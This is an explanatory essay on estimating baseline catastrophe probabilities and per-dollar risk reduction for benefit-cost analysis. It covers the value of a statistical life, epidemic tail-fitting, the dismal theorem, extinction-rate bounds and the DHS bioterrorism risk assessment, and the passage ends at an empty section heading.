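# Estimating catastrophe probabilities and risk reduction per dollar for benefit-cost analysis

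## The calculation and its two uncertain inputs

Benefit-cost analysis is a way of judging a public policy by comparing its good and bad effects in money. Governments use it for flood barriers, road safety schemes and limits on air pollution. The benefits are what people would be willing to pay for the improvement, the costs are the resources the policy uses up, and the policy passes the test if the benefits exceed the costs. A policy can pass even if some people lose from it, because the test only requires that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle. Officials therefore have to weigh separately who gains and who loses.

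Since the early 2000s a small group of lawyers, economists and philosophers has applied the same arithmetic to catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Two of the numbers they need are much harder to estimate than any in an ordinary analysis. One is the baseline probability, the chance of the catastrophe over a stated period if no new measure is taken. The other is the risk reduction, how much a given measure would lower that chance. An engineer can count the crashes at a junction before and after the council installs a barrier, but there are no such counts for an event that has never happened.

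The benefit of a measure against a catastrophe is a product of five terms:

**benefit = risk reduction × people at risk × share killed × value of a statistical life × discount factor**

The measure passes the benefit-cost test if this product exceeds the measure's cost. The formula counts only deaths, so any value people place on avoiding illness or economic collapse is an additional benefit.

### Putting money on deaths and on delay

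The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money value of preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives a simple example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group could expect one fewer death that year. The VSL is that $10 million, not the amount any one of them would pay to avoid certain death.

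Economists estimate these payments from surveys or from people's behaviour, such as how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs or how much buyers spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind the agency's standard figure, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys. They vary widely, from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars, with a mean of $10.7 million, and come from studies published between 1974 and 1991. In surveys, people's answers often respond too little to the size of the risk reduction, so someone may name much the same sum for a cut ten times as large. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) attributes this partly to the tiny risks that researchers ask about.

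Other agencies use different figures. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) currently uses a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). Swapping one official figure for the other changes a result by about a third, partly because of inflation, but the two probabilities can be wrong by far more.

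The discount factor accounts for delay. Analysts reduce future benefits and costs by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, usually because money invested today would grow and because people prefer good things sooner. If the rate is *r*, they multiply a benefit *t* years away by 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. A benefit of $1 billion ten years from now counts as $744 million today at 3% a year and $508 million at 7%. Both rates have a long history in US regulation. EPA discounts future reductions in the risk of death at the same rates as everything else. For a catastrophe that might strike within a decade, the choice of rate matters, but it will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

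### A programme that just breaks even

A hypothetical country has 100 million people and faces a catastrophe that would kill 10% of them. The VSL is $10 million. A programme costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of the catastrophe over the next ten years from 1.000% to 0.999%. The example leaves out discounting.

The catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The programme lowers its probability by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, so it saves 100 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $1 billion, which is what the programme costs.

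The programme saves about 100 people only in expectation. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and saving 10 million people, and otherwise it makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. A road barrier with the same expected benefit might actually save about 100 people.

If the programme instead lowers the probability to 0.998%, it saves 200 expected lives, the benefit doubles to $2 billion, and a marginal project now returns two dollars for every dollar spent. Analysts could not tell from any record of outcomes which assumption is right. Even if the catastrophe were a repeatable event, a statistician would have to observe roughly 400 million ten-year periods before the gap between 0.999% and 0.998% reached twice the standard error. Analysts can instead ask how large the effect would have to be for the programme to pay for itself (break-even analysis), but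 somebody must still judge whether the real effect is that large.

### How far the value of a statistical life stretches

The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk, so applying it to a catastrophe is a problem, but a less serious one in this example because each citizen's risk changes only slightly. Each citizen's risk of death falls by 1 in a million (a 1 in 100,000 chance that the programme averts the event, times a 1 in 10 chance of being among the dead), and each citizen's share of the cost is $10. People make choices about risks of that size, and EPA applies the VSL to rules that lower individual risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

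The standard VSL becomes doubtful when a measure reduces each person's risk by a large amount. In *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, the economist James Hammitt (2020) calculated how fast the rate should fall for a person with $60,000 of wealth, a 99% chance of surviving the year and a VSL of $10 million. That person would pay at a rate of $9.9 million per statistical life for a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000, $9.2 million for 1 in 1,000, and $4.9 million for 1 in 100. At the last rate, the person would pay $48,600 of the $60,000, and Hammitt finds even that sum implausibly high. The standard VSL therefore seems usable for reductions up to about 1 in 1,000 per person, but above that it probably overstates what people could pay.

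Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, also worry about the opposite error. They call the VSL a "local measure" and would expect people to pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain or likely death. The two views are compatible. If the person in Hammitt's model starts with only a 50% chance of survival, the rate for a tiny improvement roughly doubles, to $19.5 million, but the rate for an improvement of 10 percentage points falls to $0.6 million because the person's wealth is limited. Countries face the same limit, and Martin and Pindyck point out that a VSL multiplied by a national population can easily exceed the country's output over the next 40 years. In the example, 10 million deaths at $10 million each come to $100 trillion. No one could pay that sum, and it is useful only when multiplied by a small probability.

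A catastrophe also puts everyone at risk together, whereas most VSL estimates come from workers who face the risk of dying singly, in accidents. EPA lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, and finds too little evidence to adjust VSL for most of them. Hammitt thinks it plausible that dread and catastrophic scale raise VSL, but considers the evidence on the size of the effect weak. EPA's Science Advisory Board (SAB) accepts that people may pay a different amount for protection that covers everyone than for protection that covers only their own household, but it also sees no basis yet for an adjustment. Martin and Pindyck show that a government facing several potential catastrophes can choose the wrong set of policies if it judges each one in isolation, even when the events are independent, because each is big enough to change what society would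 pay to avert the others.

I think these problems have a modest practical effect. They might shift a result by a factor of two or so for programmes of ordinary size, and nobody has settled in which direction.

### Why the baseline matters only through what a measure can remove

A high baseline probability does not by itself justify any spending. The formula contains only the risk reduction, and the baseline enters through a second equation:

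**risk reduction = baseline probability × relative risk reduction**

In the example, the baseline risk is 1% and the risk reduction is 0.001 percentage points, so the relative risk reduction (the reduction as a share of the baseline) is 0.1%. The phrase "cuts the risk by 0.1%" is ambiguous, and a reader who takes it to mean 0.1 percentage points will overstate the benefit a hundredfold.

No measure can remove more risk than exists, so a low baseline risk caps the benefit. The caps are as follows, with the example's other inputs unchanged.

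| Baseline probability | Benefit of removing the whole risk | Relative risk reduction at which $1 billion breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 trillion | 0.01% |
| 1% | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | 1% |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | 10% |
| 0.001% | $1 billion | 100% |
| 0.0001% | $100 million | impossible |

(The top row is too generous. Removing a 10% chance of an event that kills one person in ten lowers each person's risk by 1 in 100, where Hammitt's rate is about half the standard VSL.)

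How much an error in the baseline probability matters depends on whether the evidence is about a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. If an analyst has reason to think that a measure would prevent a tenth of catastrophes, a baseline ten times too high makes the estimated benefit ten times too high. If the analyst estimates the reduction in percentage points directly, the baseline only limits how large that reduction can be.

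The judge and law professor Richard Posner largely skipped this step in the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, an early attempt at benefit-cost analysis of such risks. Posner divided yearly spending on a risk by the loss the event would cause, and treated the result as the probability implied by that spending. For a ten-kilometre asteroid, Posner put the loss at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubled to include future people who would never live, at $50,000 each. The $50,000 reflected a hundredfold cut in the value of life for very improbable deaths, and Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, found none of the arguments for this cut persuasive. The cut also had the strange result that a smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, valued at a more usual $2 million each, was five times as costly as human extinction.

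Parson's more basic objection was that Posner did not consider how spending changes the probability. The right amount to spend on avoiding a risk is zero if no available measure can lower it, however terrible the event, and may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure can eliminate it. In the simple case where 1% more spending always lowers the probability by *a*%, the best level of spending is *a* times the expected loss. If *a* is 0.1, that is a tenth of what Posner's rule would give.

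Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, counting the value of all future human lives. That is a vastly larger benefit than official analyses allow.

### Converting between periods

Forecasters give probabilities per year, per decade or per century, and the cost of a measure has to cover the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, used the Indian Ocean tsunami as an example. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills an average of 2,500 a year, and this yearly loss should be compared with the yearly cost of a warning system.

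Converting a probability from one period to another uses the chance that nothing happens. If the yearly probability *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, cites an official estimate of 0.33% a year for the flooding of New Orleans, which is almost 10% over thirty years. Conversely, if the probability over a long period is *P*, the probability for each of its *n* equal parts is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, convert a 17% risk per century into 1.85% per decade this way, and the same risk is about 0.19% per year. Simple division would have given 1.7% per decade, which is close enough for most purposes, but it is inaccurate for large risks. A 90% risk per century is 20.6% per decade, while division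 gives 9%.

The calculation assumes that the risk is constant over time, which is an empirical claim. Shulman and Thornley concede that most of the danger from AI and pandemics may come after the next decade, in which case 1.85% is too high for the coming decade, though they also expect people to be better prepared later.

### Converting between definitions

No formula converts one definition of catastrophe into another. Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. Yet the estimates for engineered pandemics that they collect use four other thresholds:

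- a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years: 7.6% by 2100, which they derive from forecasts on the website Metaculus
- at least 1 billion deaths: 10% by 2100, the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes
- human extinction: 2% by 2100, from the same conference
- existential catastrophe, which includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential: 3% over a century, from the philosopher Toby Ord

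At today's population, a 10% fall means fewer than 1 billion deaths, so the milder event has the lower estimated probability. No single forecaster could consistently believe both figures. They differ because different people gave them at different times.

An estimate can depend more on the threshold for catastrophe than on who makes the forecast. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%, fifty times lower. The 17% above combines his estimates of existential catastrophe from AI (10%) and engineered pandemics (3%) with the 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which Shulman and Thornley assume would kill at least 5 billion people. As they note, the pandemic figure is probably too low for their definition of catastrophe, because a pandemic could kill 5 billion people and still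 leave survivors who recover. The AI figure could be too high, because humanity might permanently lose control of its future without 5 billion deaths.

A threshold also excludes smaller events. An analyst who has probabilities for several sizes of event can apply the formula to each size, using the share of people killed at that size, and add up the results without counting any event twice. Parson suspects that for bioterrorism and climate change, the largest part of the expected loss may come from mid-sized events that are too small to meet most definitions of a global catastrophe.

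## Probabilities from historical records

The simplest way to estimate a baseline probability is to count past events and divide by the number of years. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) list five epidemics that began after 1900 and killed at least a million people. COVID-19, which had only just begun when they wrote, is a sixth. Six in about 125 years is roughly 5% a year. If such epidemics start independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 10.4%.

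Counting gives less precise estimates for more severe events because fewer have occurred. Only one of the six, the 1918 influenza, killed more than 1% of humanity within a few years. One event in 125 years gives an estimate of 0.8% a year, with an interval from 0.02% to 4.5%.

If an event has never occurred, the record gives only an upper limit on its probability. The chance of *n* years without the event, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> for a yearly probability *p*, drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians usually treat higher values as excluded. No epidemic has killed a quarter of humanity in the 125 years since 1900, which excludes yearly probabilities above 2.4%. That limit is equivalent to 21% a decade, which is too loose to help set a budget. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with the event and one without, turns the same record into an estimate of 0.8%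 a year. The rule gives the same estimate for an epidemic that kills everyone, because that has also not happened in those 125 years.

### Fitting a curve and extending it

Small epidemics are much more common than large ones, so researchers fit a curve to the sizes of past epidemics and use it to estimate how often very large ones occur. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, did this with four centuries of data:

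1. They measured each epidemic by its intensity, meaning deaths divided by world population and by duration. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year.
2. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, and dropped epidemics that were still active or that vaccines or treatments had ended. To be safe they dropped everything after 1945, which left 395 epidemics.
3. They set a threshold of 0.001 deaths per thousand per year, about 8,000 deaths a year at today's population. 62% of the epidemics fell below it.
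4. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for values above a threshold, to the other 38%.
5. They combined the curve with the number of epidemics that began each year, which varied ninefold over the period.

The fitted curve is:

**share of epidemics with intensity above *i* = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113)<sup>−0.71</sup>**

Setting *i* to 5.7 gives a probability of roughly 0.35%, so about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as the 1918 influenza. For large values of *i*, the curve is close to a power law with exponent 0.71, so doubling the intensity lowers the probability by only 39%, and an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely.

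Marani and colleagues first estimated that an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 now recurs every 400 years on average. After they corrected an error, the estimate became 879 years (95% confidence interval 730 to 1,081), or a probability of 0.11% a year. The yearly probability ranged from 0.11% to 0.89% over the four centuries studied, so it is now at the bottom of that range. They also estimated that a pandemic like COVID-19 recurs every 59 years at the death rate reported up to 2021, or every 209 years at eight times that rate, which allows for deaths that lockdowns and other controls prevented. Both COVID-19 estimates predate the correction and are probably too short.

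The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Marani and colleagues produced it by changing each historical figure at random by up to 50%, so it leaves out the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. The shape matters most beyond the largest observed event, where there are no data to test it. For a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity in one year, about 17 times the intensity of 1918, the corrected rate and the same exponent give about 0.015% a year. In a conference abstract from before the correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity recurs in less than 12,000 years. One reader, commenting on the forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, fitted a power law with a cut-off to the same dataset and got much lower probabilities for extreme events. The comment is only an informal check, but the dataset does have fewer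 epidemics on the scale of 1918 than the curve without a cut-off predicts.

The records are also uneven over time. Of the 72 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list, 11 are from the eighteen centuries up to the Black Death and 61 are from the period since. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* (2025) uses 5,338 Chinese epidemic records, only 247 of them from before the Ming dynasty, and notes that better documentation may explain part of the increase after 1400.

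### Simulating next year

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues instead used historical data as the input to a simulation. Each simulated outbreak starts with one infected person. The model draws the pathogen's transmissibility, its fatality ratio and the timing of the response from distributions based on past outbreaks, and simulates the disease spreading through thousands of local populations linked by commuting and air travel. The researchers simulated the next year 100,000 times for influenza and coronaviruses and counted how often deaths exceeded each level.

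The estimated yearly probability of a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths is 4.2%. It falls to 2.6% for 25 million deaths, 0.6% for 100 million and 0.1% for about 220 million. The estimated average is 2.5 million deaths a year, and the 1.4% of simulated events that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all deaths.

Their best-known result, which advocates of pandemic spending often cite, is that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a probability of 2–3% a year. The figure appeared in the 2023 working paper and is unchanged in the chapter that the World Bank published in *Disease Control Priorities* in September 2025. *Broad-acting antivirals*, a 2026 review, gives a similar 2.5–3.3%. But the chapter puts reported COVID-19 deaths at 6.5 million, and its tables give 4.5% a year for a pandemic with more than 8 million deaths. A probability of 2–3% matches a toll of 22 to 35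 million. The model probably counts unreported deaths too, which would explain the mismatch, and *Will there be a warning for the next pandemic?* (2026) puts the true toll of COVID-19 above 27 million. Pairing the 2–3% with the reported toll therefore underestimates the risk.

Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because the estimates leave out HIV-like diseases, bacteria, unknown pathogens, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Their confidence intervals cover only the randomness of the simulation. Outsiders cannot rerun the simulation because the model code is proprietary.

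### Where the estimates disagree

| | Marani and colleagues | Madhav and colleagues | Cirillo and Taleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 395 epidemics, 1600–1945 | 100,000 simulated years | 72 epidemics, 429 BC–2020 |
| Pandemic like COVID-19, per year | 0.5–1.7% (before the correction) | 2–3% | no estimate |
| Pandemic like 1918, per year | 0.11% | 0.3–0.5% | no estimate |
| Average deaths | no estimate | 2.5 million per year | 7 million per epidemic |

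The row for 1918 needs a conversion, because Marani and colleagues measure an epidemic's deaths per year and Madhav and colleagues measure its total deaths. At 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year for three years, an epidemic like 1918's would kill about 130 million people today. Madhav and colleagues' tables give a probability of 0.5% a year for 110 million deaths and 0.3% for 150 million, which is three or four times Marani and colleagues' estimate. The two groups probably disagree about how often dangerous epidemics start. Modern medicine cannot explain the gap, because Marani and colleagues based their curve on data from before it, which should make their estimate the higher one.

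Above about 220 million deaths, the order probably reverses and the fitted curve gives the higher risk. Between 110 and 220 million deaths, the simulated probability falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, much faster than a power law with exponent 0.71, which brings the two estimates close together. One reason is that the simulation caps how severe a virus can be. According to the technical annex in Sharma and colleagues' *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, no simulated influenza virus initially infects more than three people per case or kills more than 29% of those who fall ill. Those limits are reasonable for natural influenza, but they largely determine how bad the worst simulated pandemics can be.

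### Why the average depends on the cut-off

The expected loss depends on the whole curve, and if the tail is fat, it depends mostly on the far end. Take a power law in which every event kills at least *L* people and the probability of more than *x* deaths is (*L*/*x*)<sup>*α*</sup>. Suppose that no event can kill more than *H* people. The average number of deaths is then

**average = *L* + *L*<sup>*α*</sup> × (*H*<sup>1−*α*</sup> − *L*<sup>1−*α*</sup>) / (1 − *α*)**

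If *α* is above 1, the terms with *H* shrink as *H* grows, and the average approaches a fixed value. If *α* is below 1, the average keeps growing with *H*. The table shows both cases for events that kill at least 200,000 people.

| Highest possible toll (*H*) | Average if *α* = 2 | Average if *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 395,000 | 2.3 million |
| 80 million | 399,500 | 7.8 million |
| 800 million | 399,950 | 25 million |
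| 8 billion | 399,995 | 80 million |

Cirillo and Taleb's data look like the right-hand column. In their 72 epidemics, the median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and found a tail parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to an *α* of 0.62. Without a limit on deaths, such a distribution has an infinite mean. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, concludes that nobody should base risk management on the expected average. An epidemic cannot kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb also calculated means using the world's population as the upper limit on deaths. With that limit, the mean for the large epidemics was 20.1 million deaths, against 13.9 million in the raw data, and the mean for all epidemics was 7 million.

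Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the tail parameter stayed above 1 when they changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, and when they removed up to seven epidemics. But they acknowledge that its standard error is 0.52, so a value below 1, and with it a finite mean, is within the margin of error.

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits them equally well. Corral simulated 72 epidemics from the fitted log-normal, and they passed Cirillo and Taleb's two main tests for a fat tail, as the real data had. A power law fitted adequately only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising as Corral raised the size threshold, as expected from log-normal data.

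The dispute matters less for benefit-cost analysis than it seems, because whichever curve an analyst uses, the average depends on how the analyst treats events far larger than any on record. Corral's fitted values imply a finite mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, higher than Cirillo and Taleb's. More than half of that mean comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than are alive.

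Averages taken directly from the record have a similar problem. Bernstein and colleagues estimated in 2022 that diseases from animals kill an average of 3.3 million people a year. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) objects that the 1918 influenza alone raises this figure almost tenfold. This is a fair warning that the average is imprecise, but leaving 1918 out would be just as arbitrary, because rare large events cause most of the expected deaths.

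### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a fat tail can break benefit-cost analysis altogether. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the result the "dismal theorem". It starts from the question of how much present consumption a society should give up to have one more unit of consumption for certain in the future. In a standard economic model the answer is proportional to

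**∫ e<sup>−*ηy*</sup> *f*(*y*) d*y***

Here *y* is the growth of consumption on a logarithmic scale, *η* measures aversion to risk, and *f*(*y*) is the probability density of each outcome. A catastrophe is a very negative *y*. The term e<sup>−*ηy*</sup> is the value of an extra unit of consumption to people who have become that poor, and it grows exponentially as *y* falls and consumption approaches zero.

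If *f* is a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of bad outcomes falls faster than their severity grows, and the integral is finite. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data, and averaging over the spreads that the data allow produces a distribution whose tail shrinks only like a power of *y*. An exponential grows faster than any power, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that the society should give up any amount of present consumption for that one extra unit. More data would not change the result, because any finite amount leaves some uncertainty about the spread.

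The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. The theorem holds only if there is a fat tail and the value of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. In practice, both losses and payments have limits, because a society, like the individuals in Hammitt's calculations, cannot lose or pay more than it has.

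In the formula for a measure's benefit, the loss cannot exceed the whole population multiplied by the VSL, so the expected loss is finite. Weitzman had also considered a limit of this kind, set by a parameter similar to a VSL for civilisation as a whole, and found that the answer depended heavily on its value. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) was much more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the theorem's technical details. Nordhaus's reply is convincing against the literal theorem, and no government has to spend everything on one risk. But the estimate is still unstable, because the analyst has to choose the limit, and with a fat tail that choice can change the result tenfold.

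### What humanity's survival implies

How long humans have survived is evidence about the probability of extinction, the far end of the curve. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e<sup>−*μt*</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and a one-in-a-million chance at 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie et al. therefore consider the true rate likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the 10% limit to 1 in 870,000.

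One objection is that a long record of survival might reflect only luck. Any species that studies its past will find that it survived, however dangerous that past was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. If this happens by chance at a constant rate and takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, few species would ever produce scientists. Those that did would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. A 200,000-year history is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. In this model, the bias weakens the 1 in 87,000 limit by less than a factor of two and the 1 in 14,000 limit by a factor of about 1.2.

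The reply fails if science always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Every surviving species would then have a long history, and its length would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some human groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things were widespread in Europe. They also found their limits consistent with two pieces of evidence that do not depend on human survival: fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates, which reach at most about 1.8 per million species-years, and the survival of *Homo erectus* for over 1.7 million years. The reply seems strong enough that the limit can be trusted to within a factor of a few.

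A natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.01% per decade, and no programme against natural extinction could reduce the risk by more than that. This limit applies only to extinction. Humanity could have lost a tenth or even half of its members many times in prehistory and still be here, so its survival is little evidence of how likely the smaller catastrophes that dominate most benefit-cost analyses are.

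### Engineered pathogens and advanced AI

All these methods assume that the future resembles the past in the ways that matter. This is roughly true for natural epidemics, although travel and contact with animals have increased the danger while medicine has reduced it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how humanity's survival record can still be used to check claims about a natural hazard that modern life has made worse. If the extinction risk from natural disease is above 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions must have multiplied it by at least 14, or at least 870 on the tightest limit.

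New technologies have no natural rate to multiply. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude them from their limit and think they are probably more dangerous than natural hazards. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. At those odds, if 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit.

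An engineered pathogen may not resemble those in any historical dataset. Its designers could choose properties that rarely occur together in nature, so the caps in Madhav and colleagues' simulation would not apply. The chance of an attack also depends on who has the skills and the motive, and both can change within a few years. Madhav and colleagues excluded attacks and laboratory accidents because including them would have meant modelling terrorist organisations and the safety practices of individual laboratories.

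The record for advanced AI is shorter still. If systems capable of causing a catastrophe have existed for three years without causing one, that record excludes only yearly probabilities above 63%. The limit applies only to the systems of those three years, and developers keep replacing them with more capable ones. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) similarly argues that further breakthroughs in weapons will probably allow more devastation than anything in the past.

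Historical records can still give a minimum for some of these risks. A programme of better masks, ventilation or vaccines would work against both natural and engineered pandemics, so an analyst can calculate the benefit from natural pandemics alone and check whether it covers the cost.

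## Probabilities from causal models and official risk assessments

When a catastrophe has no historical record, analysts can break it into a sequence of steps, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply. Some of the steps may have happened before, or researchers may be able to test them, even if the whole sequence has never occurred. Each probability has to be conditional, which means that the analyst estimates it on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened:

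**P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …**

The table applies this to a deliberate pandemic, with invented numbers for a ten-year period.

| Step (given all the steps above it) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group seriously tries to cause a pandemic | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| The group obtains a suitable pathogen | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| The authorities fail to stop the group | 40% | 60% | 90% |
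| The release starts an outbreak | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| The outbreak spreads worldwide | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| The disease kills 10% of people despite all countermeasures | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| **Product** | **0.01%** | **0.12%** | **1.3%** |

For each step, the high figure is 1.5 times the central one, which is 1.5 times the low one. Two well-informed people could easily disagree that much about any single step. But over six steps, the high product becomes 11 times the central product, and 130 times the low one. In the hypothetical country used earlier, a $1 billion programme would have to remove about 10% of the risk to break even at the low product, and less than 0.1% at the high one.

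Independent errors would mostly cancel. If each estimate were equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, the product would be within a factor of 2.25 of the truth 78% of the time. But a single analyst's errors are probably not independent, because someone too pessimistic about one step is often too pessimistic about the rest.

Analysts make a different mistake if they forget that each step's probability is conditional on completing the earlier steps. Suppose that one group in ten is skilled and has a 90% chance of completing each of two steps, while the others have a 10% chance. The average success rate is 18% per step, and multiplying the averages gives 3.2%. The true chance that a randomly chosen group completes both steps is 9%, because half the groups that complete the first step are skilled.

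Step models are useful for benefit-cost analysis because most measures act on one step. A measure that halves the probability of one step and leaves the others unchanged also halves the overall probability. An analyst can therefore estimate the relative risk reduction by looking at that step alone, but needs the overall probability to convert it into percentage points.

### Biological attacks and laboratory accidents

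The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. It covered 28 biological agents, 27 natural and one engineered. The contractor, Battelle, built an event tree, a branching diagram of the events that could follow a terrorist group's decision to attack. Dozens of specialists in biological weapons estimated probabilities for the branches, such as the choice of target and agent, and epidemic models provided estimates of the consequences. DHS used the results to rank the agents by risk. The published rankings counted only deaths, according to the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, although DHS had also run versions for illness and direct economic losses.

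DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the assessment, and its committee published a very critical report in 2008. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), an article by five committee members, summarised the objections. The epidemic models required data that did not exist for any of the 28 agents, so the results looked much more precise than they were. The committee also found mathematical errors, and concluded unanimously that the assessment was unsuitable for managing risk. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt the input that was credible and substantiated.

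The committee's main objection was that the event tree treated terrorists' choices as chance events, like earthquakes, with experts giving a probability for each choice. Parnell and colleagues argue that multiplying so many small numbers made every threat look negligible. They say that experts using this method before the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have given low probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to planes as the weapon, and would have dismissed the risk. This example is not very convincing, because any particular target and weapon really was improbable in advance, and an event tree is meant to add up the risk across all of them.

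A better objection is that terrorists respond to defences. Suppose attackers use route A 70% of the time, with a 50% chance of success, and route B 30% of the time, with a 40% chance. Their overall chance of success is 47%. If a measure blocks route A but attackers still choose it 70% of the time, their overall chance falls to 12%, a relative risk reduction of 74%. If they always switch to route B instead, their chance is 40%, and the relative risk reduction is only 15%. An event tree that holds attackers' choices fixed can therefore greatly overstate how much a defensive measure reduces risk, even if its baseline probability is right.

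The committee proposed three kinds of model that calculate the attackers' best choices instead of asking experts to guess them. One treats both sides' actions as decisions, another lets the attacker respond to visible defences and the defender respond to the attack, and the last uses game theory. All three depend on assumptions about what attackers want and know, and those assumptions are also hard to test.

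The consultancy Gryphon Scientific avoided some of these problems by estimating how much the risk changes when laboratories work on modified strains instead of natural ones. The US National Institutes of Health had commissioned it to assess gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2016) describes the eight-month study of modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses, which assessed laboratory safety quantitatively, security threats "semi-quantitatively", and benefits. The government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016), drew on the results for its recommendations.

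A comparison of this kind needs fewer inputs because anything that affects both strains equally, such as how often laboratory workers make mistakes, cancels out of the ratio. But a benefit-cost analysis also needs the absolute risk. If a modified strain is ten times as risky as a natural one, the extra risk is 0.9 percentage points when the natural strain's risk is 0.1%, but only 0.0009 points when it is 0.0001%.

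Large models are also hard to check. The biosecurity researcher Lynn Klotz had less than a month to comment on Gryphon's thousand-page report, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz 2015) covers only the chapter on laboratory safety.

### What a laboratory trial adds

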